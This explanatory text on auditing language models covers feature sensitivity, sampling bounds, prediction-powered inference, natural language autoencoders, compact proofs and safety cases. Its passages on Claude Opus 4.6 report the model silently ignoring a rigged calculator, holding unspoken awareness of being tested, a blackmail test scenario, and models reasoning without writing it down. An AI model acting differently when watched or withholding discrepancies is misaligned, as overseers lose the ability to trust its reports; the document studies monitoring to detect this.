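Inputs that activate a feature don't show which similar inputs fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to no more than half of their new texts, and 23 of those to no more than a fifth. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the texts that got no response as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for other texts that did activate the feature. An auditor who labels a feature "harmful requests"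 might therefore wrongly assume that it activates on every harmful request.

### Testing an explanation on new inputs

An explanation usually fits the inputs that suggested it, so the auditor needs to test it on different inputs, just as testing patterns among failures requires a holdout half. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this rule to descriptions of features. One language model writes a description using passages from one set of articles. A second model uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active in passages from other articles.

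The choice of passages matters at both stages. The first model receives passages with weak and moderate activity as well as the strongest ones. The second also receives passages where the feature is inactive, including some chosen because a similar feature is active. Those are harder to distinguish from passages where the feature itself is active, so they can expose a description that is too broad, such as "money" for a feature that responds only to foreign currencies.

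Random test inputs can be wasteful if the explanation concerns something rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested how well descriptions of neurons in image networks matched the neurons' activity across all images. Paying people to label every image would have cost about $600 per description, and a small random sample might not contain the described object at all. They used a cheap image model to guess where the object appeared, sampled more heavily from images where those guesses and the neuron's activity suggested a strong link, and corrected for the uneven sampling with importance weights. This needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy. They also used a better way of combining the raters' answers, about 13% of which were wrong. Together, the two changes cut the cost of their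 study from $108,000 to $720.

An auditor can test an explanation of a failure in a similar way. Suppose the explanation is that the shop's chatbot miscalculates a refund when the order was in a foreign currency and the customer paid in two parts. The auditor should draw new conversations with both conditions, with only one of them, and with neither. If the chatbot miscalculates refunds as often with only a foreign currency as with both conditions, the two-part payment was probably a coincidence in the cases the auditor chose to explain.

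## How can explained cases support a claim about all inputs?

An explanation that passes its tests on new inputs still covers only the inputs tested. To learn about the rest, an auditor can count how often the explanation holds in a random sample, combine a few explanations with an easier measurement on many inputs, or try to prove that the mechanism works on every input.

### Counting the inputs on which an explanation holds

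Suppose an auditor explains 100 randomly chosen conversations, and the same explanation holds in all of them. An explanation either holds in a conversation or doesn't, so the rule of three applies, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the explanation fails in at most 3% of all conversations.

In the running example of 10 million conversations a day, a 3% bound allows up to 300,000 exceptions a day, 3,000 times the number of failures.

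Explaining more cases lowers the bound slowly. To show that exceptions make up less than 1 in 1,000 conversations, the auditor needs 3,000 explanations without an exception. At two hours each, that is about three years' work for one person. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 explanations, which would take 300 years. Patel and colleagues' program could label the 300,000 graphs for $15,000 to $180,000, but its mistakes would matter more than the size of the sample. If it wrongly reported an exception in 1 of every 1,000 graphs, it would produce about 300 false exceptions.

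The auditor also has to decide what "holds" means before looking at the cases. For the shop's refund chatbot, it might mean passing the earlier test of swapping in another order's currency signal. An auditor who keeps adjusting the explanation until it fits all 100 cases needs 100 new cases to count how often it holds. A vague explanation, such as "The chatbot works out the refund from the order record", may hold in every conversation and still be compatible with most of the mistakes the chatbot could make.

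A more precise explanation will have more exceptions, many of them harmless. Franco and colleagues found several families of circuits behind correct answers to one simple naming task, so an explanation based on one family would not hold for many prompts that the model answers correctly. Counting exceptions measures how often the model works in the way explained, which may have little to do with how often it fails.

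Counting works better for claims about what the model usually does. If the currency explanation holds in 90 of 100 randomly chosen refund conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that it holds in at least 83% of all refund conversations. A developer can use that estimate to judge whether repairing the currency lookup would affect most refunds.

### Explaining a sample of flagged and unflagged cases

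The auditor can learn more from the same 100 explanations by first taking a quick measurement on many conversations. Suppose the auditor suspects that a faulty mechanism causes the failures. The auditor trains a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to flag conversations where this mechanism may be active. The probe flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. The auditor then explains 50 random flagged conversations and 50 random unflagged ones.

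| Group | Conversations | Explained | Show the mechanism | Estimated total | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 50 | 25 | 1,000 | 710 to 1,290 |
| Unflagged | 998,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Up to 58,000 |

This method is called *two-stage sampling*. The estimate of 1,000 conversations in a million matches the share of failure-prone conversations in the running example. The auditor now has 25 explained cases of the faulty mechanism, and would probably have found none by explaining 100 conversations chosen at random.

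The upper limit is much less informative. Fifty unflagged cases without the mechanism show only that it occurs in at most 5.8% of the 998,000 unflagged conversations, or about 58,000. Using all 100 explanations on unflagged conversations would only halve that number, and reducing it to 1,000 would take about 3,000 explanations.

A separate test of the probe could lower the limit with much less work. Suppose the auditor collects 59 conversations known to involve the mechanism, without using the probe to find them, and the probe flags them all. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the probe flags at least 95% of such conversations. If the flagged group contains at most 1,290 conversations with the mechanism, the unflagged group then contains at most about 70. But this assumes that the 59 test cases resemble the ones in real traffic. If the auditor wrote them, the test set may leave out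 the cases that neither the auditor nor the probe would recognise.

Grading also gives a tighter bound on failures than explaining does. With a budget of 20,000 grades, the auditor can grade all 2,000 flagged answers and expect to find about ten failures. If the other 18,000 grades go to random unflagged answers and all pass, the failure rate in that group is at most about 170 per million. The explanations allow for the faulty mechanism in up to 58,000 unflagged conversations per million, so they mainly help the auditor decide where to look.

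### A general way to combine cheap and expensive measurements

The probe in the example gives only a yes or a no. Many signals give a score, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine such scores with a smaller number of trusted measurements. Let g(x) be the score for conversation x, used as a prediction of whether the mechanism is present. Let m(x) be 1 if an explanation shows the mechanism and 0 if it does not. With scores for N conversations and explanations for a separate random sample of n,

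estimated share = (1/N) Σ g(x) + (1/n) Σ [m(x) − g(x)].

The first sum is over the N scored conversations and the second is over the n explained ones. The first term would be right if the scores were right on average. The second term estimates their average error and corrects for it. The estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, as long as both samples come from the same distribution and the auditor did not use the explained cases to build the score. Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator.

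For large samples, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(s²_e/n + s²_g/N),

where s²_e is the variance of the scores' errors, m(x) − g(x), and s²_g is the variance of the scores themselves. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on the errors. With poor scores, the interval can be wider than one based on the explained cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the scores get, so that useless scores have little influence.

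If the auditor explains some conversations with a higher probability than others, each correction has to count for more when the conversation was unlikely to be chosen. With π(x) as the probability of choosing x from the N scored conversations, the formula becomes

estimated share = (1/N) Σ g(x) + (1/N) Σ [m(x) − g(x)]/π(x).

In the example, each explained case from the flagged group represents 40 conversations, and each from the unflagged group represents 19,960. If one of the 50 unflagged cases had shown the mechanism, the estimated total would have risen from 1,000 to about 21,000.

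When a mechanism is rare, the large-sample interval can be far too narrow. Suppose the auditor explains 100 conversations chosen purely at random and scores the mechanism's probability as 0.5 for flagged conversations and zero for the rest. Four times out of five, the 100 will include no flagged conversation. If the auditor also finds no sign of the mechanism in them, all the observed errors are zero, and the formula gives an interval of 0.096% to 0.104%. But 100 cases cannot rule out that the probe misses the mechanism in up to 3% of conversations. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that do not rely on the large-sample approximation, and an auditor of rare failures should use those or the exact bounds for each group.

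### When the signal is confident and wrong

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, had this problem with 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. That rate, about 1 in 640, is close to the share of the failure-prone kind in the running example. They tested three methods that use a model's predictions both to choose which transactions to label and to correct the estimate. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, the methods' nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6%, 82.0% and 63.4% of the time. When transactions were chosen uniformly at random, coverage was 92.1%, whether or not predictions were used to correct the estimate.

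The researchers suspect that the rarity of fraud made the intervals unreliable, since even a uniform sample of this size would contain only about six frauds. The model's predictions may also have contributed. The model had rated 39 of the frauds less than 1% likely to be fraudulent, so the guided methods were unlikely to select them. A sample that misses these frauds gives too low an estimate and too small an error bar, as with the scattered failures in the earlier importance-sampling example. All three methods selected half of their inputs uniformly at random as a precaution, but this was evidently not enough for events this rare.

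Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar weakness in tests of systems that answer questions and cite evidence. An automatic score predicted whether people would judge that the evidence supported the answer. The researchers divided the answers into ten groups by score and compared ways of choosing which answers people should check. Giving more checks to groups where the scores implied more uncertainty reduced the squared error for 13 of 19 systems, in one case by half, but increased it by 72% for another. That system's top group had scores of almost 1, so the rule cut the group's checks from 25 to five, although people rejected 23% of those answers.

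They recommend a simpler starting point, stratified sampling by score, with checks in proportion to each group's size. After that, even the best fixed linear correction based on the scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The two-group example shows why. Every conversation in a group has the same score, so the correction adds nothing once the auditor has sampled each group separately. For a rare mechanism, though, proportional sampling would put almost all the explanations in the unflagged group. An auditor may reasonably explain more flagged cases than proportional sampling would select, as long as the unflagged group keeps a substantial share of the explanations.

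Treating related cases as independent can also make an interval too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sampled frames from broadcasts, where frames from the same broadcast resemble one another. Intervals computed as if the frames were independent contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time. Treating each broadcast as one unit raised this to between 93% and 95% in all but one setting. Auditors face the same problem because an explanation often covers a single token. Explaining ten tokens in each of ten conversations takes as much work as explaining one token in each of 100. But if all the tokens in a conversation behave alike, the upper bound on the share of exceptional conversations is 26% with ten conversations, compared with 3% with 100.

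### Translating internal activity into text

Attribution graphs take too long to read in large numbers, and a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic has developed a tool that falls between the two. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary English.

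1. Run the model under study on some text and record its internal activity at one token, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Give those numbers to a second copy of the model, the "verbaliser", which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description to a third copy, the "reconstructor", which tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Adjust both copies so that the reconstruction gets closer, and repeat.

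If the reconstructor can recover the numbers from the description, the description must contain much of the same information. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the internal activity. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In some early runs the descriptions became garbled, so the researchers first train the verbaliser on ordinary summaries.

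The descriptions contain many false details. One description, for the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such record of what a model was "thinking". The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things that the internal activity did not contain.

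They therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then check these by other means. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as though the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data, in which questions had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language.

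In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that the auditors had rigged to return 492 and gave the correct answer of 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. These explanations account well for the individual cases, but the researchers chose the cases because they were strange, so the explanations don't show how often either mechanism operates.

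To estimate how common test awareness was, the researchers also described the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens from each response, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses met this criterion in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

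An auditor should be careful with those percentages, because false alarms could inflate them. One description in 50 is enough for a transcript to count as test-aware, so a false alarm at one token in 290 would produce the 16% by itself. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are usually much rarer, at most about one token in 5,000. But they may be more common on test transcripts, where a description of an exam-style question can easily look like a reference to an exam. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding tool also counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

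The measure can also miss real cases. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed in its responses. Those responses were thousands of tokens long, and only a small part of them expressed awareness. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token response show signs of awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only 18% of the time.

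Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a good case that the measure at least moves in the right direction. It rose when they shifted the model's internal activity towards a state associated with being tested, and fell when they shifted it the other way. It also fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic. They recommend using the measure to compare tests, and say that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

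For the same reason, prediction-powered inference can't turn these rates into estimates of how often the model suspects a test. Its correction needs at least a small sample in which the auditor knows whether the model suspected a test, and nobody can observe that directly.

Token use also limits the tool. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so 50 per conversation comes to 25,000 tokens, or 25 billion for the million conversations in the example. An auditor would more likely use it on the flagged conversations and a sample of the others. Even there, it would often miss what the auditor was looking for. In a game where AI auditors had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. None of them had access to the model's training data.

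Anthropic has nevertheless moved its research in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks and now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to monitors. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

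Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Proving that a mechanism works on every input

A proof could avoid the sampling problem. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a small model to prove a minimum for its accuracy over all possible inputs. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Its single attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

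There are about 17 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find its exact accuracy. A *compact proof* guarantees a minimum accuracy with much less calculation. It combines a program that computes a number from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any model with that design, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. For anything the explanation leaves out, the program uses the values that would lower accuracy most.

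One of the proofs uses the fact that an attention head averages over the numbers it reads. For example, the model must be right on the input 5, 17, 40, 12 if it is right on every simpler input that keeps 40 as the largest number, keeps 12 at the end, and fills the remaining places with copies of one number from the original. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

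The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof on 151 separately trained models. The table shows the average results for some of them.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for parts that vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |
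| Approximate one part, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The guarantee falls because the proof can combine worst cases that cannot occur on the same input. Suppose one input makes the first part of a model contribute 10 points and the second part none, while another input does the reverse. The total is 10 both times, but taking the lowest value of each part separately gives a lower bound of zero. A better understanding of how the parts vary together raises the guarantee, and the trick in the table doubles the guaranteed accuracy this way.

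Gross and colleagues consider small unexplained errors the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. If ten steps each add an error of up to 1 in either direction, the errors will mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 3 or less. Unless we can explain why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. In the researchers' own model, combining the worst cases for several approximations gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens. Hilton's independence calculations, described earlier, take that approach, but they don't guarantee anything.

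Even the second proof in the table is weak when failures are rare. Its guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows a failure rate of 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate. An auditor could get the same bound at 95% confidence from 64 random inputs if the model answered them all correctly. Unlike the sampled bound, the proof does not depend on the luck of the sample or on how often each input occurs. If it certifies a particular input, the model will be right on that input even if a hostile user sends nothing else.

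Researchers have since extended the method to models that add numbers on a clock face and to related problems in group theory. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, because a more accurate explanation leads to a tighter guarantee. But *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the key bottleneck is that people have to write each proof by hand, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both compact proofs and the verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues still work only on small models.

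Other researchers have proved narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model about the size of GPT-2 that its developers altered to make it easier to verify, partly by replacing some attention heads with ordinary programs. They then verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, on a declared set of 1,280 prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a finding about one input to a region of slightly altered versions of it. The method does not cover replacing one word with another, the kind of change an auditor of conversations would care about most.

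Software may eventually write such proofs for much larger models. Someone would still have to define failure precisely enough for a proof, which is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but hard when the failure is bad billing advice.

### From explained cases to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer wants to argue from 100 explained conversations that a model fails in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. The table lists the steps in that argument and the main premise each step depends on.

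| Step | Premise that bears the weight | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations of the 100 cases are right | Nothing outside the explanation affects the result | Altering the model's computation in each case |
| The model works the same way on nearly all inputs in the pool | The choice of cases was random, and the auditor would have noticed an exception | Counting or two-stage sampling |
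| When the model works this way, it almost never fails | No other part of the model can override the mechanism | A proof, or a very large number of graded answers |
| The exceptions seldom fail either | The auditor can find exceptions and test them | Grading a random sample of exceptions |
| Real use resembles the pool | No input becomes much more common, and few are new | Comparing old and new traffic |

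If the explanations are right, the rest of the argument comes down to one formula:

failure rate in use ≤ k (v + u w) + s.

Here u is the largest plausible share of exceptions in the pool, v is the failure rate when the mechanism operates, and w is the failure rate among exceptions. As in the earlier bound for changing traffic, k is the limit on how many times more common any input can become, and s is the share of later traffic that breaks this limit.

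The 100 explained cases give u = 3%. If the auditor must assume that every exception fails, the bound can't be lower than 3%, whatever the other values. For the bound to reach 1 in 100,000, fewer than 1 in 3,000 exceptions could fail, even if the traffic never changed and the mechanism never failed. Showing this would take about 9,000 exceptional inputs without a failure, and an auditor whose explanation held in all 100 cases has not yet found any exceptional inputs.

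The claim that the mechanism prevents failures is even harder to support. Testing can support it, but showing that v is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 answers without a failure, as many as the auditor would need without explanations. Explanations therefore reduce the testing needed only if the auditor can show by reasoning that the mechanism rules out failures. A proof does this for most inputs to the model that finds the largest of four numbers, but no comparable proof exists for a chatbot.

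Even without a proof, explanations can serve as prior evidence. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, raising the auditor's initial confidence from 90% to 94% would save more than 60,000 tests. But the auditor would have to justify the increase to someone who may not find the explanations convincing.

Uncertainty also adds up across the premises. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%.

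Explained cases provide much better support for the claim that a model is unsafe. In the two-stage example, the 25 confirmed cases show that the faulty mechanism operates in at least 710 of the million conversations. This lower bound requires correct explanations and random sampling from the flagged conversations, but no assumption about the 998,000 that the probe did not flag.

A developer might change the system instead of trying to prove that the model is safe. It could run the probe on every conversation and pass the flagged ones to a person, which would mean about 20,000 handovers a day in the running example. This would prevent most of the failures if the probe catches nearly all conversations with the faulty mechanism, but the 50 explained cases from the unflagged group do not rule out 58,000 such conversations in every million.
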